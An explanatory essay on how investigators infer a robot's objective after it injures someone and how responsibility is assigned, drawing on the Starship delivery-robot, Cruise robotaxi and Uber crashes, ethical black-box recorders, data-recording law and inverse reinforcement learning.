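# Identifying a Robot's Objective After It Causes Harm, and Whether the Machine Can Be Responsible

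## What it means for a robot to have an objective and for someone to be responsible

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response, under the control of a program. Robots now carry food along pavements, help patients out of chairs and drive taxis, and sometimes they injure people. Investigators then ask what the robot's objective was, because the answer helps explain why the injury happened and whether it will happen again. The injured person, the insurers and perhaps a court ask who is responsible. Engineers work mostly on the first question, and lawyers and philosophers mostly on the second. Both questions are hard to discuss clearly because people use "objective" and "responsible" in several senses and switch between them.

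An accident in Tempe, Arizona, raised both questions. On the morning of 22 September 2023, a six-wheeled Starship Technologies delivery robot backed into Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, and knocked her down. Van Buhler (2023), the campus police officer on the case, described the garage camera footage. The robot had earlier stopped and backed up as a car tried to enter the garage, apparently to keep clear of it. A little later it passed Perez, she stepped behind it, and it abruptly reversed into her. This time the officer could see nothing in front of it. The robot rolled a few feet away, reversed towards her again as she lay on the ground, and stopped short of her. Van Buhler recorded that there was no crime. Perez sued in 2026, and her lawyers say she suffered a spinal fracture (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*,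 2026).

### How a robot chooses its next move

Most robots repeat the same cycle many times a second. Sensors such as cameras and distance finders deliver readings, which the program uses to estimate where the robot is, what is around it, and how those things are moving. The program then chooses an action, the motors carry it out, the world changes a little, and the sensors read again. In many designs, each step is a separate piece of code that an engineer can open and check. In a robot that runs on one large neural network, estimating and choosing may happen together, and there may be no separate estimate to inspect afterwards.

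A robot's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it perceives. A programmer can write the policy by hand (for example, "stop if anything comes within a metre"), or a training process can produce it from a very large number of trials. This kind of training requires a measure of success, so engineers supply a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or step.

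The standard way to formalise these parts is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy names an action for every state. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that deals in part with analysing an agent's behaviour after it has caused harm, models autonomous agents as policies operating in a Markov decision process.

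A hypothetical delivery robot has stopped halfway across a driveway. The state consists of whether a car is turning in and whether a person is standing behind the robot. The robot can go forward or reverse. The reward is +10 for getting across, −2 for backing up to the kerb without touching anyone, and −100 for any collision. If a car is turning in, going forward succeeds eight times in ten and ends in a collision the other two. If a person is behind the robot, reversing hits her nine times in ten, and she steps aside the other time. The average reward for each choice is as follows.

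| True situation | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Car turning in, nobody behind | −12 | −2 |
| Car turning in, person behind | −12 | −90.2 |
| No car, nobody behind | +10 | −2 |
| No car, person behind | +10 | −90.2 |

For example, the −12 is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100). The best policy is to reverse when a car is coming and nobody is behind, and to go forward in the other three states. A realistic version would have the same parts but run over many steps, so the value of reversing would include whatever the robot could still gain once back at the kerb.

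### Five things "the robot's objective" can mean

In the driveway example, the objective seems clear from the reward function: get across without hitting anyone. For an actual robot, "objective" can refer to at least five different things.

One meaning of a robot's objective is the *designer's aim*, which is what the people who built or ordered the machine wanted from it. This is nearly always wider than anything in the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who had to write software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole to whatever height a technician set. The programmer never considered that a patient might be in the way. A technician later sent the device to tabletop height with a patient still underneath, and it crushed the patient. Everyone involved no doubt wanted patients to stay unhurt, but the program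 included nothing to protect them.

The *training reward* is an attempt to express the designer's aim in numbers, and it leaves out parts of that aim. If the −100 in the driveway example applied only to collisions that a front bumper registers, training would not discourage the robot from backing into people. After training, a policy can run for years without anyone computing a reward, so the question of which reward the robot was maximising when it caused harm may have no answer.

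At that moment the robot usually has an *active command*, which may be a destination, a setting, a spoken instruction, or a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) that the program uses to compare possible movements. In the X-ray case the active command was "tabletop height", and the machine carried it out exactly. The Tempe case may depend on this sense of the word. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), Perez's complaint lists both Starship and an unnamed remote operator, who Perez alleges either failed to intervene or steered the robot backward into her path. If the operator steered, the active command was to reverse, and any purpose behind it was a human's.

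Training can also give a policy a *learned goal* that differs from both what its makers wrote down and what they intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program trained to tell wolves from huskies so that it can warn a farmer. If every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow and every husky in a town, the program may learn to detect snow, and may then label a wolf in a town as a husky. The same thing can happen to a policy that moves a machine. A delivery robot whose training never put a person behind it could learn to retreat from anything large, and nobody would notice until someone stood behind it. Cano Córdoba defines an agent's intention as the state of the world that it plans toward. Cano Córdoba adds that agents trained by trial and reward have no explicitly modelled beliefs or reasoning, so an observer has to infer their intention from behaviour,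 with some degree of confidence.

Finally, the *ascribed goal* is the one an observer reads into the robot's movements. Perez told the officer that the machine "tried to leave and then tried to back into her again". People often talk about machines this way, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a theory of the practice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can predict and explain by crediting it with beliefs, desires and rationality, and many computers already qualified in the 1990s. Such an ascription can be useful without matching any particular part of the program. It can also be a poor guess, and two abrupt reversals, one that knocked Perez down and one that stopped short of her as she lay there, are weak evidence that the machine wanted to hit her.

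Confusing these senses leads to statements that are true but misleading. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". The robot may have made the movement that the active command called for, but it is very unlikely that its designers wanted it to kick a child.

### How a harmless objective can injure someone

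A robot's choice depends on its estimate of the situation as much as on its objective. It is convenient to call that estimate a *belief*, meaning whatever the program currently registers as true, and the term implies nothing about consciousness.

Suppose the driveway robot's front camera mistakes a patch of glare for a car, while its rear sensor misses the woman behind it. The robot then estimates that it is in the situation in the top row of the table, where reversing is best, when it is actually in the one in the last row, where reversing is by far the worse choice. So it backs into her, although its reward function puts a penalty of 100 on hitting anyone. Nothing is wrong with the objective in any of the five senses, except perhaps the ascribed one.

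The estimate does not have to be flatly false for this to happen. Let *p* be the probability that the program assigns to someone standing behind the robot while a car really is turning in. Reversing is then worth −2 − 88.2*p* on average, against −12 for going forward, and it comes out ahead whenever *p* is below about 0.11. A robot that puts the chance at 5 percent reverses. One that puts it at 20 percent drives forward. Their reward functions are identical. (Strictly, a Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. When it has to estimate the state, engineers speak of a *partially observable* process.)

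The mistake can also be one of timing. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a self-driving car whose objective is a shopping trip to a supermarket. On a street striped with tree shadows, a child runs out from behind parked cars. The shadows delay detection by a few seconds, and the car then hands control to a passenger too late for the passenger to take over. The car hits the child.

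A wrong objective can cause the same collision as a false belief. If the driveway robot had perfect sensors but no penalty for hitting pedestrians, it would back away from an oncoming car into a woman it had correctly detected. The two robots would look the same on the garage cameras, but their makers would need to improve the sensors of the robot with the false belief and change the reward of the one with the missing penalty.

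### Harm as end, means, side effect or accident

With belief and objective both in hand, one can say what place an injury had in the robot's plan.

The harm is the *end* when the objective itself rewards it, as when a reward function gives a positive number for striking a pedestrian. Outside weapons, hardly anyone would write such a reward function. The harm is a *means* when the plan depends on it. A robot rewarded for a clear path might learn that shoving people clears the path, even though the shove itself earns no reward. The harm is a *foreseen side effect* when the robot's estimate includes it and the robot goes ahead with a plan that doesn't depend on it. If the driveway robot's penalty for hitting a person were 5 instead of 100, reversing into a woman it had detected would be worth −4.7 on average, which is still better than −12, so the robot would reverse. The harm is an *accident*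 when the estimate did not include it, as with the glare and the blind rear sensor.

One can tell a means from a side effect by imagining that the contact had left the person unhurt and exactly where she was. The robot escaping the car would still have escaped, but the shoving robot's path would still have been blocked. Strictly, though, the shoving robot's plan requires only that she move, not that she be bruised. Theories of intention differ on whether someone who intends the shove also intends the bruise.

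Whether an act was deliberate can depend on how it is described. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried an automated system for tracking and targeting aircraft, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew meant to destroy the aircraft but did not mean to destroy an airliner, so an inquiry has to state which description it is using when it calls the act deliberate or a mistake.

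The other complication arises only with machines, because the harm may have been foreseen by the machine, by the people in charge of it, or by both. In another of Porter's invented cases, an army sends a missile with a learned component to destroy a terrorist group's munitions factory. The missile destroys the factory and kills nobody on the ground, but debris blocks and contaminates a village's only source of clean drinking water. In Porter's version, the people in charge had not foreseen this. If the missile's software had predicted the path of the debris and given it no weight, while the officers knew nothing, the harm would be a side effect in the machine's plan and a surprise to the officers. If instead the officers had known and the software had no representation of water at all, the harm would be a side effect in the officers' plan that the software had not predicted. The officers'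 own foresight is what counts in deciding whether to blame them.

### Who is responsible, and in what sense

"Responsible" also has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

*Causal responsibility* means only that someone or something was a cause of the outcome, not necessarily the sole or main one. A storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck. Porter and colleagues recommend testing whether the factor was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. In Tempe, the robot's reversing, Perez's stepping behind it, and the company's decision to run robots on that pavement all pass this test. England's health service advises staff who investigate patient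 safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues answer that causing a harm is only one of the conditions for blame or liability, and that remembering this makes the word much less threatening.

*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. For example, Arizona law requires a company that runs a delivery robot to have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take physical control of it. A robot can have tasks, but in Porter and colleagues' framework only people and institutions can have duties.

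To be *morally responsible* for a harm is to be a fitting target of blame for it (or, for a good outcome, of praise). On most accounts, this requires some control over the event and some ability to foresee it. Porter's thesis treats a harm as attributable to someone if it makes sense to appraise them morally for it, whether or not they deserve blame. In one of its cases, a care home uses a lifting robot that adapts to each resident's preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower roars outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. Porter argues that the injury is attributable to the people who took part in the decision to have a robot do the lifting. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, or if the purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on residents.

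*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a crime normally requires both the prohibited conduct and a mental element, meaning intention, recklessness or knowledge. Negligence, a civil wrong, requires no such mental element. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Under strict product liability, a defect that causes injury can be enough, even if no one was careless. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, points out that someone can also be vicariously responsible for harm they did nothing to cause, as an employer typically is for an employee's wrongs.

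Responsibility can also mean a *duty to give an account* of what happened and why. Some writers treat this as part of moral responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which concerns civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, reproduces a list in which the moral question is who is accountable or answerable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum contrasts accountability with liability. Liability is a search for someone to blame and to pay, and once that person is found, the others can relax. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome. This duty is separate from blame, because a company can owe an explanation when nobody did anything wrong. In Tempe, Van Buhler asked Starship for the robot's own footage and learned that getting it would take about 24 hours after the robots had returned to their dock. KYMA reports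 that the company provided the footage, but the police report records only the request.

The robot's objective matters much more for some kinds of responsibility than for others. It hardly matters for causal responsibility, because the wheels push with the same force whatever the program's objective. For strict product liability, it matters only as evidence. Perez's complaint pleads strict product liability and negligence, and alleges that the self-driving software and sensors were defective. Her lawyers could support that claim with evidence of a blind rear sensor or a reward function that gave no weight to pedestrians, without showing that the robot was trying to harm her.

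Negligence concerns people's conduct, such as how they tested the robot and whether the operator was watching. The robot's learned goal matters if the company knew of it or should have known. If Starship's engineers had seen robots in trials back up without regard to anyone behind them, that would be strong evidence against the company because it would help show what the engineers knew.

The mental element in criminal law makes the defendant's purpose central. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so the defendant is a human being or an institution. A person who deliberately drives a robot into someone intends the harm even if the robot's software was built to avoid collisions, and a prosecutor would care about the robot's "objective" in the sense of the active command. Moral blame for people similarly depends on what they were aiming at and what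 they could have foreseen. Whether a robot's own objective could ever make the robot blameworthy is a separate dispute.

The objective matters most for the duty to give an account. "It reversed because it registered a car" and "it reversed because nothing in its training counted against hitting her" are different explanations, and the injured person has some claim to know which is true. Cano Córdoba's thesis gives a related reason to study machine intention. Courts treat premeditated acts, negligence and honest mistakes differently, and understanding why a system acted as it did helps to separate the sources of a harm. The thesis does not address who must pay. In the Tempe case, an explanation would have to draw on the robot's stored readings, estimates and commands, including any commands from a remote operator, because the garage cameras recorded only where the robot went.

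## What robots record, and what the record showed in the Cruise crash of 2023

Investigators can use a robot's readings and commands after an accident only if the robot stored them. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent to continuously record sensor readings and the relevant parts of the robot's internal state. They argued that this device would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out.

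The black box records time-stamped data from the robot's sensors, decision-making process and motors. Data flows only into the box, so recording cannot change what the robot does. When the storage fills up, new records overwrite the oldest ones. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes the kind of investigation the box should support, modelled on air and rail practice. Investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat, separately from any attempt to assign blame. To find out why, they draw a graph that links each event to the events that caused it. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

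Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her assistance robot, which should raise the alarm, does nothing. A paramedic sees it moving around the flat and describes it as aimless. The black box data show investigators that the robot had been losing its connection to the flat's sensor hub for a day, that its navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had been asking aloud for help with the connection. It had no record of the fall, so it had failed to detect the fall rather than ignored it. Because Winfield and colleagues also invented the data, the case shows what a log is for but is not evidence that real logs will be as clear.

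### Which fields could reveal an objective

In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact directly with people. In the draft, one record identifies the robot and names a responsible person, and another counts the stored records. The rest, called robot data records, describe what the robot sensed and did.

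| Field in a robot data record | What it stores | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Motor demand | The value the program asked a motor for | Which movement the program ordered |
| Motor actual value | The value the motor reached | Which movement occurred, and whether it differed from the order |
| Touch, infrared, line-following, gyroscope, accelerometer and temperature readings | Raw numbers | What the robot could have detected |
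| Camera frame, microphone clip | A still image, a sound recording | What was in front of the robot and what people said |
| Battery level, Wi-Fi status | Numbers | Whether the robot was in working order |
| Text command | A typed or spoken instruction | The active command, if a person gave one |
| Text reply | The robot's answer | What it told the user |
| Decision code and reason | A number for the next action and, optionally, a reason in words | The chosen action and perhaps the grounds for it |
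| Manufacturer's own field | Anything | Depends on the manufacturer |

Most of these fields describe movements or the conditions in which they happened. The driveway robot that mistook glare for a car and the one with no penalty for hitting people would record the same motor demand. A camera frame could show the glare, but not that the program had classified it as a car. The text command is more useful because it records an objective directly, but a delivery robot may get only one instruction at the start of a trip and choose every later movement itself.

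The remaining field records the robot's decision. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and stores the code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". If the Starship robot in Tempe had stored "vehicle ahead" each time it reversed, investigators would know much more than they could learn from the garage cameras. Even so, "obstacle detected" states only what the robot believed, and the reader has to infer that it aimed to avoid the obstacle. That inference is easy for this robot but could be hard for one with several aims at once.

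The field is also optional, like every other field in the table. Its reason may be blank, and each manufacturer decides what its codes mean. The only items a robot data record must contain are for bookkeeping, such as the robot's clock time and a checksum that reveals corrupted data. The draft has no dedicated field for the robot's estimate of what is around it or the actions it considered and rejected, although a manufacturer could put these in its own field.

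The draft suggests storing motor and short-range sensor values every two seconds and camera images every ten. That may be often enough for a slow indoor robot, but it could miss an event as short as the most important pause in the Cruise crash, which lasted about a twentieth of a second.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a black box in an accident they staged in Bristol. The robot was an exoskeleton, in this case a powered frame worn on the arms. It detected electrical activity in the wearer's muscles and drove motors at the elbows to help with lifting. The black box stored 12 values once a second: readings from the biceps and triceps of both arms, the signals that activated the two elbow motors, and each elbow's position, torque and temperature.

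Volunteers played the people involved. Only the man playing the victim knew the whole story in advance, so the witnesses saw events for the first time as they happened. The two investigators stayed away during the performance and beforehand knew only the type of robot. Their leader, Carl Macrae, was an expert in accident investigation and had co-written the 2020 framework, so this was not an independent trial of it.

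In the story, Paul is wearing the exoskeleton in a warehouse when he gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's extra strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding, but the manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

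The log settled the second dispute. Every value dropped to zero at the moment of Paul's fall, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had cut the power as part of the plan. The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of power loss, which is a little too strong, because a broken recorder could also produce them and the participants later recommended adding a "heartbeat" record that confirms the robot is on.

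The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that he might not have. However, an unplanned fault had kept the muscle readings out of the log, and the investigators did not trust the conclusion without them. Paul's intention was in dispute, and the readings would have helped because they come from the wearer's own effort. Even so, they might not have been enough, because Paul could have shoved Mike with a shoulder, or so briefly that the movement fell between two samples.

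Afterwards the investigators said they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more pointed questions. They also saw a danger in reading it first, because a log is persuasive but covers only part of what happened. No second team worked without the log, so the exercise doesn't show how much the log improved the findings. But with the log, the investigators could decide between two accounts of Paul's fall, which they could not do from testimony alone.

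### What the law makes machines record

Laws requiring machines to record data apply to particular kinds of machine, and few require a record of why a robot acted as it did. The best-established laws cover cars. The European Union has required an event data recorder in all new cars since July 2024. In the United States, federal rules specify what a recorder must store if the manufacturer fits one. These recorders save speed, braking and similar data for a short period around a crash. In December 2024, US regulators decided to lengthen the recorded period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 in future models.

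Pedal and speed data can help establish whether a person or the software was in control. After a fatal crash in Texas, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply but the United States does not, requires a separate kind of recorder in cars with systems that keep them in their lane without constant supervision. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or begins an emergency or "minimum risk" manoeuvre. An investigator can learn from the log which type of manoeuvre was under way, but not what the software had registered when it selected that manoeuvre.

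The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, but the Act does not list the fields a robot must record. Under the original timetable, these duties start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law.

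The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to requiring an ethical black box. If a machine operates with some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve after it leaves the factory, its control system must be able to record data on its safety-related decision-making, and the data must remain available for a year. But the regulation allows the data to be used only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A person injured by the machine would have to get the data another way, such as through a court order.

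### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned two investigations and filed both reports with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car and went frame by frame through recordings of what it had sensed, predicted and planned. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline and criticised some of their conclusions. The table counts seconds from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

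| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi detects the woman, classifies her as a pedestrian and begins tracking her. |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She walks through the taxi's lane on a crossing, against the signal. The taxi speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver is approaching. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
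| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software, which has registered occupied space ahead, orders braking and steering. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph. |
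| 5.8 | A mismatch between the rotation of its wheels makes the software abandon the manoeuvre. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

The taxi's first impact with the woman and the dragging had different causes. The Nissan threw her into the taxi's path, and Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so the taxi had about two seconds to react. Exponent estimates that human drivers need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that companies promote driverless cars partly for their fast reactions.

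By 4.8 seconds before impact, the taxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but when the software planned the taxi's own route, it did not consider that the two might collide. Koopman also objects that the taxi accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

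### Why investigators could read the taxi's aim

The taxi ran a woman over, stopped, and drove on with her underneath. Cruise's engineers had written the possible responses to a collision as separate, named manoeuvres, and the car's data showed investigators which one the software had selected. From the movement alone, an observer might have supposed that the taxi was trying to flee or that it gave her life no weight.

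According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's collision detection subsystem detects an impact and chooses a response based on what the car hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seems. In some cases the car stays where it is, and in many others it pulls out of traffic. On 2 October the software chose what Exponent calls an "outermost lane stop" over an emergency stop. Its active command at the moment of harm was therefore to pull over at the edge of the road, in order to move the car away from active traffic.

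It chose this command mainly because it was wrong about where the woman was. The software located an impact by using its tracking of nearby objects just beforehand. By then she was so low and so close to the car that the laser sensors used for this could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. Its response to a side impact was to pull over, which was milder than its response to a frontal one.

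A second mistake was in the taxi's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane when it first stopped and had no need to move, but because of the wrong label, the software did not classify the spot as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent counts the map error as a contributing factor and the mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause.

While the taxi was dragging the woman, a camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body was resisting the car's movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The taxi stopped because the software treated this mismatch as a vehicle fault, not because it recognised a person. Without the mismatch, the taxi might have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet, or a full block.

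The software had stopped classifying the object in front of the car as a pedestrian, but that did not cause the dragging. After a collision, the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, so an unknown object got the same response as a pedestrian. Exponent could rule out the classification error as the cause because it had Cruise's documents on how the software chose a response as well as the data from the crash.

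In the terms of the previous section, the dragging was an accident in the taxi's plan. The plan did not need the woman to be there, and the estimate behind it did not include her under the car. There is also some direct evidence that the estimate was at fault. The software could make an emergency stop for a frontal collision, and Cruise reported that with an updated collision detection subsystem the taxi would have stayed where it was. Cruise was describing its own repair, but its account fits Exponent's findings.

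The taxi's objective was at fault as well as its beliefs. The software moved the car off about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after such a collision a car should wait for remote staff, and should not move until the position of every nearby person is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. A taxi that followed this rule would have stayed still even though it had mistaken the collision for a side impact and its map was faulty. Its designers had prioritised clearing the road. Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced that choice, but the published reports do not establish this.

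Cruise also blacked out much of the Exponent report to protect business information, and Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. The component that predicted how people and cars would move was a deep neural network, so the named manoeuvres explain what the taxi did with a prediction but not how the network produced it. A robot that runs on a learned policy from end to end may have no named manoeuvres to look up.

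### When the harm comes from not acting

The car's objective was harder to infer from its movements in Uber's crash of 18 March 2018, because the car mostly kept going. The test car, with an operator at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times. The design did not account for people crossing a road away from a crossing.

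Up to that point, the software had again misjudged its surroundings while pursuing an ordinary objective, following a test route. According to Smart Cities Dive, it correctly detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it did not make an emergency stop. By then the situation was beyond what Uber had specified for the braking system. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to step in. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

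The design rule suggests that Uber's engineers had left the emergency to a human. They had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. An investigator with only the log of that final second would see that the machine had registered a collision ahead and did not make an emergency stop, and could easily conclude that the software placed no value on avoiding people. A log can record that the software never gave a braking order, but the reason may be in a specification that the car does not carry.

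The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages, so Herzberg's family could not have relied on this report in court, even for its account of the software.

### Who holds the data

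The Cruise investigators had detailed data because Cruise had designed the taxi to record it and chose to let them see it. The police could have impounded the car on the night of the crash, but Quinn Emanuel found that they let Cruise take it in exchange for a 14-second video and that officers followed the car back to a company building. The video showed the collision but ended before the dragging. Cruise began copying the full data from the car at 1:30 a.m. A 45-second recording from nine cameras, which included the dragging, was ready at 2:14, but Cruise's system did not notify any employee until 6:28.

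By then an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the taxi had moved on, dragging the woman underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45. More than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators later that morning, but its press team kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. In the meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video, in several cases over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging unless someone asked. Officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles say they learned of it from another agency. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the staff meant to deceive anyone, but called their approach fundamentally flawed.

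Exponent, too, worked from what Cruise supplied, and stated that it could not guarantee that the material was accurate or complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. The evidence about the collision also still conflicts. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, a remote assistance operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" of the taxi, and Koopman accepts that she was at least partly on it. Exponent concluded from its video analysis that she was lying face down in the lane before contact. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers tried to interview two of the remote operators, but one declined and the other did not reply. None of this suggests that Cruise altered the data, but outsiders had no separate copy to compare it with. Tamper-evident logs would help outsiders check for alterations, but they would not supply data that a company never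 collected.

A lawsuit against Tesla shows how the same dependence can lead to a legal dispute. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible in August 2025 and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

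In Benavides v. Tesla, the two sides argued partly over the car's own record of the crash. The plaintiffs said that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes, and that Tesla denied having it until an expert they hired recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose. The plaintiffs faced practical as well as legal difficulties, because someone had to know the data existed, get the right hardware and be able to read it.

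Tesla has appealed the verdict. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, 凤凰网 reported. The appeal was still pending later that month.

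## Why one recorded episode fits many objectives

The Cruise investigators could look up the taxi's aim because engineers had written it into the software as a named manoeuvre. If a robot's software contains no such names, or its maker will not release them, an investigator has to work backwards from what the robot did. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses the usual task of finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function. The investigator starts with the observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice.

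Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted machines to learn skills from experts, and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to copy a behaviour can use any reward that helps to reproduce it, even if it wasn't the demonstrator's own. An accident investigator, however, needs to know the reward the robot was actually maximising.

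### Why a reward of zero always fits

Ng and Russell recognised that a policy is usually optimal for a large set of reward functions, and they called this degeneracy. The set always includes the reward function that gives zero to everything, because under it all the robot's options are equally good, including the one it took.

The algebra gives the same result. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell's for a robot that receives a reward *R* for each state it enters. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the robot follows its policy, and let A be the same table when it takes some other action instead. The policy is optimal exactly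 when, for every such action,

(P − A)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

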